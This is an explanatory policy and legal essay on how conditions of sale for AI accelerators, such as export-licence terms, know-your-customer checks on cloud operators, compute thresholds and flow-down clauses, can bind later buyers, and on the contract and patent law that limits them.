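# Conditions on the sale of AI hardware: how buyers can be made to accept oversight and pass it on

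## The AI hardware chain and the conditions a sale can carry

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, processors that perform a neural network's multiplications and additions in large parallel batches. A condition of sale is a promise a buyer must make, or a requirement it must meet, to receive this hardware. The seller can write the condition into a contract, a government agency can attach it to an export licence, or a legislature can put it into law. It can cover whom the buyer serves, what the buyer computes and reports, and whether the buyer lets inspectors into the building. In the United States, most public conditions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. Sellers can add private conditions, and Nvidia, the dominant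 designer of accelerators, does so.

### From the designer to the tenant's customer

The hardware chain for an H100, an accelerator that Nvidia released in 2022, ends with a person typing a question into a chatbot. Several companies along the way handle the chip without owning it, and the last two parties never physically handle it.

| Party | What it does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (Nvidia) | Designs the chip and sells the finished product | Owns the design, and the chip until the first sale |
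| Foundry (TSMC, in Taiwan) | Makes the processor from silicon | Possession during manufacture |
| Packaging firm | Joins the processor to its memory | Possession for the length of the job |
| Server maker | Builds accelerators into servers, often eight at a time | Ownership and possession |
| Distributor | Resells the servers | Ownership, usually for a short time |
| Operator | Runs the data centre where the servers stay | Ownership and possession, for years |
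| Tenant | Rents computing power from the operator | Remote use |
| Tenant's customer | Uses the tenant's product, or rents computing time from the tenant | Remote use at second hand |

Real deals skip some rows and add others. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 counted distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators among its direct customers, so a cloud company may well buy directly from Nvidia. An operator may also house servers that a tenant owns, in which case the owner doesn't control physical access to them. Freight forwarders hold the goods for a few days without owning them.

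Some screening starts before a chip is finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced processor leaving a foundry or packaging firm is a controlled AI chip, and every way to overcome that presumption depends on a designer or packaging firm that meets the agency's criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The foundry has to collect attestations about what the chip can do, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The worry is that a designer may lie to its manufacturer. CSIS points to TSMC-made chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, a case that showed how buyers can hide behind shell companies and intermediary design firms.

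### Why conditions attach to the sale

The AI hardware chain has few suppliers at the top, so a buyer that dislikes the terms cannot easily find another source. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Nvidia's current and previous chip generations compete for much of the same memory, processor and packaging capacity. It expected China's output of AI chips to reach only 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026. Google and other American companies have rival designs, so a condition that Nvidia alone imposed might send some customers to them. A licence condition that covers every American seller leaves those customers fewer alternatives.

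The group of first buyers is also small. Two direct customers accounted for 22 and 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Together they spent roughly $78 billion. Terms agreed with a few dozen buyers could cover most of the world's new AI computing power.

The AI hardware chain widens towards the bottom. Most developers cannot afford to build data centres, so they rent, either from the very large cloud companies or from neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia (2026) now reports the two groups separately, under "Hyperscale" and a second heading that combines AI clouds with industrial and enterprise buyers. Each operator may serve thousands of tenants, and a tenant with a popular product may serve millions of people. Negotiating inspection rights with each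 of them separately would be impractical. It is far easier to settle terms once, while the seller still has something the buyer wants.

The first buyer of AI chips is often not the company that will use them. Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of those Taiwanese customers presumably build servers for other companies. A server maker's promise about how it will use the chips is worth little if it soon ships them to someone else.

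### When computing power travels and the chip stays put

Nothing physical moves below the operator in the chain, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. A tenant in one country logs in to servers in another, uploads its code and data, and receives a trained model or a stream of answers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described cloud rental as a gap in the American export controls, because Chinese companies could at the time rent chips that they could not buy. (A BIS rule of 19 November 2026 addresses such remote access through data centres in third countries.) The paper also argued that renting gives a government more control than selling does. Nobody can recall a chip once it has gone abroad, but a cloud operator can cut off a tenant at any moment and already counts each tenant's chip-hours for billing.

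Those chip-hours set an upper limit on how much computation the tenant could have done. An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A tenant with 1,000 of them for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) could therefore perform at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and in practice fewer, since no cluster runs at its peak the whole time. An operator can calculate this limit without reading the tenant's code, but can't learn from it what the tenant was computing. If a tenant spreads its work over several operators, each sees only part of it. For this reason, Egan and Heim wanted operators to cooperate with one another and with the government against evasion.

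The operator controls all of this oversight. The chip's seller has already been paid and cannot shut the chip off. So the seller, or the government behind it, has to get the operator to check its tenants and bind them to conditions.

Examining buyers means running know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed as a standard way to establish and verify who a client is. For AI hardware, the checks cover who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. A customer's customer check also covers the parties that the direct buyer serves.

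A flow-down clause binds parties further down the chain by requiring a buyer to put the same or equivalent terms into its own contracts with the next party. Suppose Nvidia's contract with a server maker forbids resale to a barred military laboratory. With a flow-down clause, the server maker must write that ban into its contract with the operator, and the operator must write it into its contracts with tenants. Without the clause, the operator would have made no promise to observe the ban.

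### Exports, reexports and transfers

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and it can carry conditions. Under the EAR, three kinds of movement may require a licence.

An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport takes an item under US export controls from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to Indonesia. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country. In January 2026 a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had moved controlled chip-making items to a factory on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the settlement in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

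These distinctions can decide whether a deal happens. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) created a way to export the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to China. BIS reviews applications to ship the chip from the United States case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but it starts from a presumption of refusal if the chip would ship from a third country.

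The ultimate consignee is the party abroad meant to receive the goods, as opposed to a forwarder that handles them on the way. When the goods are for rent, the ultimate consignee is normally the operator, and its tenants count as remote end users. Smugglers have an obvious reason to name a false consignee. In a case against the California company ALX Solutions, which Morrison Foerster also recounts, prosecutors alleged that the defendants named freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as ultimate consignees of chips bound for China. Even an honest seller may name the wrong party because, as CSIS notes, exporters generally cannot see whether a consignee passes the chips on.

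### How the rules measure a chip

Conditions need a way to tell an accelerator that matters from a graphics card that does not. The American measure is total processing performance (TPP), which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations on their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

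The H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second counts each of its 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps as two operations, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The 2023 rule controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips with high performance for their silicon area. The H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100, so it is below the ceiling of 21,000 for the case-by-case route to China.

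Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from avoiding the threshold by quoting speeds in a different number format. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, the highest score counts. BIS disregards the extra speed that some chips gain on sparse matrices by skipping the zeros.

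TPP is still a rough measure. IFP objects that it treats operations in different number formats as interchangeable, when for much AI work they are not. Nvidia's newer GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure gives it a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. But for a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers, the GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H100.

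BIS tells licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in a group. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. A condition can limit the aggregate so that a buyer can't get around the limit by ordering many less powerful chips.

### Four kinds of condition

It helps to sort conditions by what they ask about. The January 2026 rule on the H200 supplies three of the four examples here.

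Some conditions depend on who the user is. American law treats a company as restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to such a company wherever it operates, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Advanced chips for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia need a licence, just as they would for one in Shanghai.

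Other conditions depend on how the hardware will be used. An H200 exporter must certify that no end-use control prohibits the transaction. These controls cover purposes, such as building a supercomputer in China, so they can prohibit a sale even if the buyer itself is not restricted.

A condition may also require an inspection. Before H200s leave for China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that they perform as the licence application describes. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, but it must choose the sample itself and have no financial interest in any party to the deal. To cover the period after delivery, Morrison Foerster advises operators to write audit rights and a duty to cooperate with government end-use checks into their contracts.

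The last kind of condition covers what the buyer must pass on. The H200 application must describe the ultimate consignee's KYC procedures and stipulate that the receiving facility will limit what its own customers can do with the rented chips, to prevent unauthorised access. This comes close to a flow-down clause, though BIS's explanation of the rule asks for the result without dictating the wording of the customers' contracts.

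### Diversion terms and safety terms

Conditions also differ in purpose. Diversion terms are meant to keep hardware or computing power from barred users, places or uses. Safety terms govern how anyone, barred or not, develops and uses AI. They might require a developer to report large training runs, test its models for dangerous abilities or protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

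Nearly all the terms in the H200 rule that bind the buyer are meant to prevent diversion. The rule also has terms unrelated to diversion. For example, shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. BIS's summary of the conditions, at the start of the rule, includes nothing about how the Chinese buyer tests its models.

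Safety terms have mostly remained proposals. Egan and Heim cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States let only those who agree to minimum standards have its most advanced chips. A BIS rule of January 2025 was a partial step toward this. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule was meant to give the most advanced chips and models to buyers and countries willing to accept certain safety and security measures. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and finished doing so in November 2026.

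The same monitoring can serve both aims. An operator that knows its tenants and counts their chip-hours can spot both a front company for a foreign army and a training run large enough to report. But a buyer's compliance with one set of terms is no evidence that it complies with the other. A developer in California can satisfy every term against diversion and still train a dangerous model on its H100s without testing it.

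## Choosing what buyers must promise

Whoever drafts a safety term has to decide which buyers it binds, how much computing power triggers it and what proof of compliance those buyers must provide. The most detailed proposals focus on data centre operators. A seller or licensing agency could turn most of these proposals into conditions of sale by requiring the operator to agree to them before delivery.

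### Know-your-customer checks for rented chips

In 2023 no American law required cloud companies to verify who rented their AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed such a requirement for any company that rents out enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, meaning a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. They had in mind firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. They also wanted the option of extending the scheme to companies that train models on their own chips, though they thought this would probably require a new executive order.

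Egan and Heim suggested that the checks start when a tenant's total number of operations reaches the level used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. OpenAI never published the figure, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a tenant working on that scale could afford the administrative cost of the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly, and could lower it if training became more efficient or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

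Operators would get warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A tenant running 1,000 H100s at their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would reach half of a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations after about two months, 80 percent after a little over three, and the full threshold just before the end of the fourth. If the tenant hadn't passed the identity checks by then, the operator would cut it off. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. Most tenants use far less than a frontier developer does, and anyone who wants thousands of linked chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team anyway.

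Each tenant above the threshold would give the operator proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of its directors. For every beneficial owner (a person who controls the company or holds at least 25 percent of it), the operator would also record a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number. It would check these details against government registers, ask in broad terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the tenant sublet it to. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as a training run by a tenant that had mentioned only running a finished model.

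The operator would report a tenant to the government only if the tenant matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggested signs such as being on the Entity List, having money of unclear origin, having strong links to a country of concern, and requesting far more computing power than leading models need. Only the last sign has much to do with safety, and the others would mostly catch diversion.

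A tenant on the Entity List would need a licence to go above the threshold, and the government could order an operator to pause or end service to anyone who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also saw a way to add safety terms later. In 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and cybersecurity. If those promises became mandatory, then before granting a developer access, operators could demand confirmation that it was keeping them.

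The scheme comes from banking, and the paper acknowledges how banking's version went wrong. American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Operators could catch an AI developer splitting its projects in the same way by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. One partial remedy is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply.

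### Four jobs for an operator

Egan and Heim's scheme is mainly about knowing who the tenant is. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked what else an operator could do for a regulator. They compared operators to airlines, which by law keep security plans and passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people. Their answer was that operators could take on four jobs:

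- Securing: protect model weights, training data and the data centre itself against theft and attack.
- Record keeping: keep high-level data on which customer used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model back to a real company after an incident.
- Verifying: confirm who a customer is and check some of its claims, such as whether a training run was large enough that the developer should have reported it.
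- Enforcing: limit or end access for a developer that lacks a required licence or breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues concluded that an operator could probably use billing data and basic technical data to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and to estimate how much computing power the training took. But without direct access to the tenant's code and data, the operator could not tell what kind of data went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. They hoped that confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a workload secret even from the operator, would one day let tenants prove such details without exposing the rest.

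This limit matters a lot when choosing terms. An operator can police a duty to report large runs using the records it already has, but it needs someone else to supply the test results to police a duty to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

Heim and colleagues also wanted the duties to apply when a company supplies computing power to itself. Otherwise Google or Meta could avoid the duties by calling a training run internal. They warned that developers would move to countries with laxer oversight unless several governments adopted the scheme together.

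### Chips in return for safety commitments

Mustafa Suleyman proposed selling the best American chips only to buyers who agree to meet minimum standards. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, extended this kind of bargain to countries in his July 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*. His model was Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted limits on its use. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

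Under *Chips for Peace*, the state signs an agreement, and a company that buys chips makes no separate promise to the seller. The company must obey its own country's AI law, and the country's access to hardware depends on that law being adequate. National regulators would presumably do most of the inspecting, so a company in a country with a strict law but a weak regulator might get chips without anyone having examined its models.

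The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a far stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training computation, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously at peak 8-bit speed would need a year to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not easily exceed the cap.

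An operator in a member country would in effect promise to keep its chips at the declared site, run only permitted work and admit inspectors who answer to the treaty members. That is much more than any buyer of AI chips accepts today. The draft treaty would also need the agreement of the two governments that trust each other least on chips.

Another proposal, Plan A, would require developers to share advances in training methods publicly. This is meant to be safe because chip monitoring would let inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit those advances. backslashN (2026) summarised the plan this way in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and asked whether it still worked given new figures on how little computing power frontier models need.

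### What governments tried

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers run identity checks, which is a flow-down duty. The legal authority came from two executive orders, Donald Trump's of January 2021 and Joe Biden's order on AI of October 2023. The proposal did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues argued for extending record keeping to them, since a dangerous model could just as well come from a domestic developer. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

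California's legislature went further in SB 1047, a bill of 2024 that covered domestic customers too. It applied to clusters able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to do the following:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
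- assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
- hold records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running.

California's SB 1047 would at first have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later and imposes duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

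The third attempt came closest to a condition of sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an operator abroad could apply to become a Data Center Validated End-User. Once BIS had vetted it, exporters could ship it advanced chips without a separate licence for each delivery. In return, the operator disclosed its customers and security arrangements, filed reports and let American officials review the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists the criteria for a later version of the programme, including a record of, or a credible plan for, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards and respecting human rights.

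In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, expanded the validated end-user programme and split it in two. A "universal" validated end-user, a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could get a single authorisation to build data centres in much of the world, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. It could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country that was not a close ally. A "national" validated end-user got an authorisation for a single country, with a cap on quantity. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

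Operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule by then, and its rule of November 2026 removed both the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation and the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. The stricter terms were never properly tested, so they offer little evidence about whether operators would have complied.

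### The case for starting from hardware

Supporters of safety terms point out that chips are easier to count than almost anything else in AI. A dataset fits on a disk and an algorithm can be emailed, but a cluster of 20,000 accelerators needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Before a training run starts, the operator also knows roughly how large it will be, but nobody can test the model's abilities until at least part of the training is over.

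They add that the amount of computing power used to train a model gives some indication of its capabilities and risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the case at length and cites research supporting the link. At the time, the computing power behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The paper proposes thresholds as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. On that view, catching some harmless models matters little, provided that few dangerous ones slip through.

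Critics dispute that few would slip through. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that larger pretraining runs drive most progress, and that events had undermined this assumption. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The law firm Cravath (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and can get powerful abilities with a fraction of the computation.

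Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, operations in two years. Running H100s for 30 days at peak 8-bit speed, a developer would then need about 540 of them instead of almost 20,000.

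### Anthropic's figures and the replies

On 4 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave the critics their best evidence so far. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would have fallen below the thresholds in SB 1047 and in the Diffusion Rule's control on weights.

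Anthropic responded by asking for a lower threshold. It had backed 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the higher figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed it trained more efficiently than they did, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

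In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN began, the commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may leave out the strongest ones. Suppose that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods discovered since then cut the computation needed by a factor of three. A developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses, but his point is sound. The computing power that matters for a safety term is the amount a dangerous ability requires, which may be well above what a typical commercial model requires. Another commenter was more pessimistic about Plan A, arguing that if frontier training takes less hardware, a secret project is easier to hide, so a pause could not last as long.

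The strict treaty draft leaves more room for efficiency gains, but only for a while. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would in three years achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations today. Its drafters anticipated this and would also restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because research happens partly in people's heads.

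Compute also has no obvious replacement as a single number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, can raise ability without changing this loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 despite a worse loss of 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker GPT-4.5 first.

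### Harmless users and sellers who cannot judge

Lowering the threshold brings in more models that pose no unusual danger. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Egan and Heim had said the burden would be light because their scheme would cover only a handful of models. Banking shows how costs can grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

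How much this objection matters depends on which duties the threshold triggers. Filing a short report about a training run takes little work, and a few hundred developers could manage it. Delaying a release or admitting resident inspectors is a much heavier burden, so it makes more sense to look at what the model can do before requiring either. A low threshold for reports, with a separate test for the heavier duties, would answer much of the objection.

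The complaint that a chip seller cannot judge whether a model is safe is harder to answer because it is largely true. Nvidia makes processors and has no access to its customers' unreleased models. Kaplan's preferred measures include tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI legislation that include evaluators with employee-level access. These measures place the duty on the developer.

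Supporters can reply that the seller can ask for a certificate from someone competent instead of making the judgement itself, much as the H200 exporter must get an independent laboratory to confirm what the chip can do. This works for security, because an auditor can inspect a data centre before the chips arrive. It works less well for model safety, because the buyer will use the chips to train models that don't exist at the time of the sale. The seller can only get a promise to test those models, and its leverage afterwards comes mainly from being able to refuse the next order.

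This suggests that conditions of sale should cover what an operator or inspector can observe, while evaluators judge models under a separate law. A seller or government that wanted safety terms could add any of the following to the more familiar terms against diversion.

| Possible term | Aim | Evidence of compliance | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify large tenants and their owners | Diversion | Company documents that match government registers | Operator, with government spot checks |
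| Refuse barred tenants | Diversion | Screening logs and records of refusals | Export-control officials |
| Keep the chips at a declared site | Diversion; also supports a treaty cap | Serial numbers that match delivery records | Seller, government or treaty inspectors |
| Report training runs above a threshold | Safety | Chip-hours, cluster layout and the developer's declaration | Operator first, then a government auditor |
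| Protect model weights from theft | Both | Security audit and results of simulated break-ins | Independent security auditor |
| Shut down a tenant on a lawful order | Both | Log of a timed drill | Government or independent auditor |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Safety | Signed report by an evaluator with access to the model | Evaluator inside the developer; the seller can only confirm that the report exists |
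| Stay below a cap on training | Safety | Continuous usage records from every declared site | Treaty inspectors, with each operator's cooperation |

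## Giving a condition legal force after the chip is resold

Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to a server maker that promises to keep them away from a barred military laboratory. The server maker sells them to a distributor, which sells them to an operator in Jakarta that doesn't know about the promise. If the operator then rents the chips to the laboratory, Nvidia may have a claim against the server maker but, export law aside, probably has none against the operator, which promised nothing.

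### Why a contract stops with the people who signed it

Under the rule of privity, a contract gives rights and duties only to its parties. In 1915 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to an early kind of flow-down clause. The tyre maker Dunlop sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew, which agreed to make its trade customers promise not to undercut Dunlop's list prices. One of those customers, the department store Selfridge, agreed to pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below list price, and then sold some below that price. Dunlop sued and lost, because Selfridge had made its promise to Dew and Dunlop had given Selfridge nothing in return.

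A manufacturer with a lawful condition would have a better chance of enforcing it today. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider, and Britain adopted a similar rule by statute in 1999. If the operator in Jakarta promises the distributor that it will refuse barred tenants, and their contract names Nvidia as a beneficiary, Nvidia can sue the operator directly.

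A condition can be enforced through contract only if the operator made a promise to someone. Two companies can agree to give a third company a right, but they can't impose a duty on it without its consent. A later buyer does take on duties if it agrees to take over the whole contract, or if its agent signed for it. It may also be liable in tort if it knew about the contract and induced a party to it to break it. That would cover a smuggler who talks an operator into breaking a resale ban, but not an honest buyer who never saw the ban.

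A chain of contracts therefore fails at the first resale where the buyer doesn't sign the clause. If one distributor forgets to include it, or the distributor's liquidator auctions the stock without it, every later buyer may owe the seller nothing.

### Why patents do not fill the gap

Two decisions of the US Supreme Court prevent Nvidia from using patents to enforce conditions on chips it has sold. Without those decisions, patents might be a good substitute for contracts, because anyone who uses a patented invention without permission infringes, even if they have no contract with the patent holder. Nvidia could then sell a chip, withhold patent permission for barred uses, and sue whoever had the chip when a barred use took place.

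*Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008) concerned computer chips. LG licensed its patents to Intel, and Intel agreed to warn customers that the licence did not cover combining Intel parts with other companies' parts. Quanta, a Taiwanese computer maker, bought Intel processors and chipsets and, despite receiving the warning, combined them with other companies' parts. LG sued Quanta for patent infringement. The Court held unanimously that Intel's sale had used up LG's patent rights in the parts, because LG had authorised Intel to sell them and they contained the essential features of the patented inventions. *Brief for Petitioner* (O'Connor, Pincus and colleagues, 2017) quotes the rule from *Quanta*, known as patent exhaustion, that the first authorised sale "terminates all patent rights to that item". The Court did not decide whether LG could have sued for breach of contract instead.

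LG had not limited Intel's right to sell, so a patent owner could still argue that it could enforce its patent against later buyers if it sold its own goods under an express restriction. The printer maker Lexmark tried this. It sold toner cartridges at full price with no conditions, or at about 20 percent off to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and give the empty one only to Lexmark. A microchip on each discounted cartridge blocked refills. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, defeated the microchip and sold them refilled. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them, including Impression Products, for patent infringement.

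Lexmark won in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. According to the summary in Justia's *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Impression Prods., Inc* (2016), the court held that a buyer infringes if it ignores lawful limits on reuse or resale that it knew about. A patent owner can impose such limits on a manufacturer it licenses, and the judges saw no reason to stop the owner from imposing them on its own customers.

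The Supreme Court reversed the decision. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Chief Justice Roberts (2017) wrote that Lexmark's restrictions might be clear and enforceable under contract law, but that its patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge. He distinguished licences, in which the patent owner trades legal rights and may choose to trade only some of them. Roberts traced the rule to an old common-law doctrine against restraints on resale. He quoted the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who considered such restraints void because they were "against Trade and Traffique".

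The Court applied the same rule to cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that a foreign sale should not exhaust a US patent because the patent gives no protection abroad. The majority's view matters for AI hardware because many accelerators are first sold in Taiwan. A sale in Taipei ends Nvidia's US patent rights in a chip just as a sale in California does.

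The law firm Finnegan notes that the Court left open the possibility of using contract law to enforce restrictions on later buyers. But the seller would then face the problem of privity again.

### Whether a restriction can run with goods

An English court solved a similar problem for land in 1848. An earlier buyer of the garden in London's Leicester Square had promised to keep it as a garden. A later owner had made no such promise, but the court held him to the earlier one because he had known about it when he bought the land. Lawyers say that such a restriction "runs with the land."

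Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, examined in *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928) whether restrictions should also bind later buyers of movable goods. The English cases conflicted. In 1904 a court refused to hold a shopkeeper to a minimum price printed on packets of tobacco. In 1926 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British Empire, stopped the buyer of a steamship from using it in breach of a charter that the buyer had known about. Chafee saw some merit in enforcing restrictions against buyers who knew of them, but worried that it would burden trade if people had to investigate the history of everything they bought.

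American courts have mostly favoured free resale, though the question was still disputed in the Lexmark case. Charles Duan (2015) filed a brief arguing that the law, to protect consumers, had long disfavoured limits on resale. Barnett and Sichelman (2017) took the other side, supporting Lexmark in *Brief of 44 Law, Economics and Business Professors as Amici Curiae*.

The law professor Molly Van Houweling revived the older debate in *The New Servitudes* (2008), which compared licences on software and other products with restrictions on land. She worried that later buyers might not know about a restriction, that it could outlive its purpose and that it could harm people outside the deal.

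These concerns carry less weight for an accelerator than for a toner cartridge. A server with eight H100s has serial numbers and costs enough to justify searching a public register before buying it. It will be obsolete in a few years, so no restriction on it can last for generations. The purpose of a condition against military diversion or unsafe training is to protect people outside the deal. But no such register exists, and a legislature willing to create one could just as easily impose the condition itself.

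### Leasing the chip, or licensing its software

A seller can also avoid the resale problem by leasing its chips instead of selling them. Nvidia would still own any accelerators it leased, and a lessee generally can't sell what it does not own. If a lessee sold a chip anyway, Nvidia could sue to recover it, even from someone who bought it in good faith. Nvidia would probably keep its patent rights too, because the Supreme Court tied patent exhaustion to a sale.

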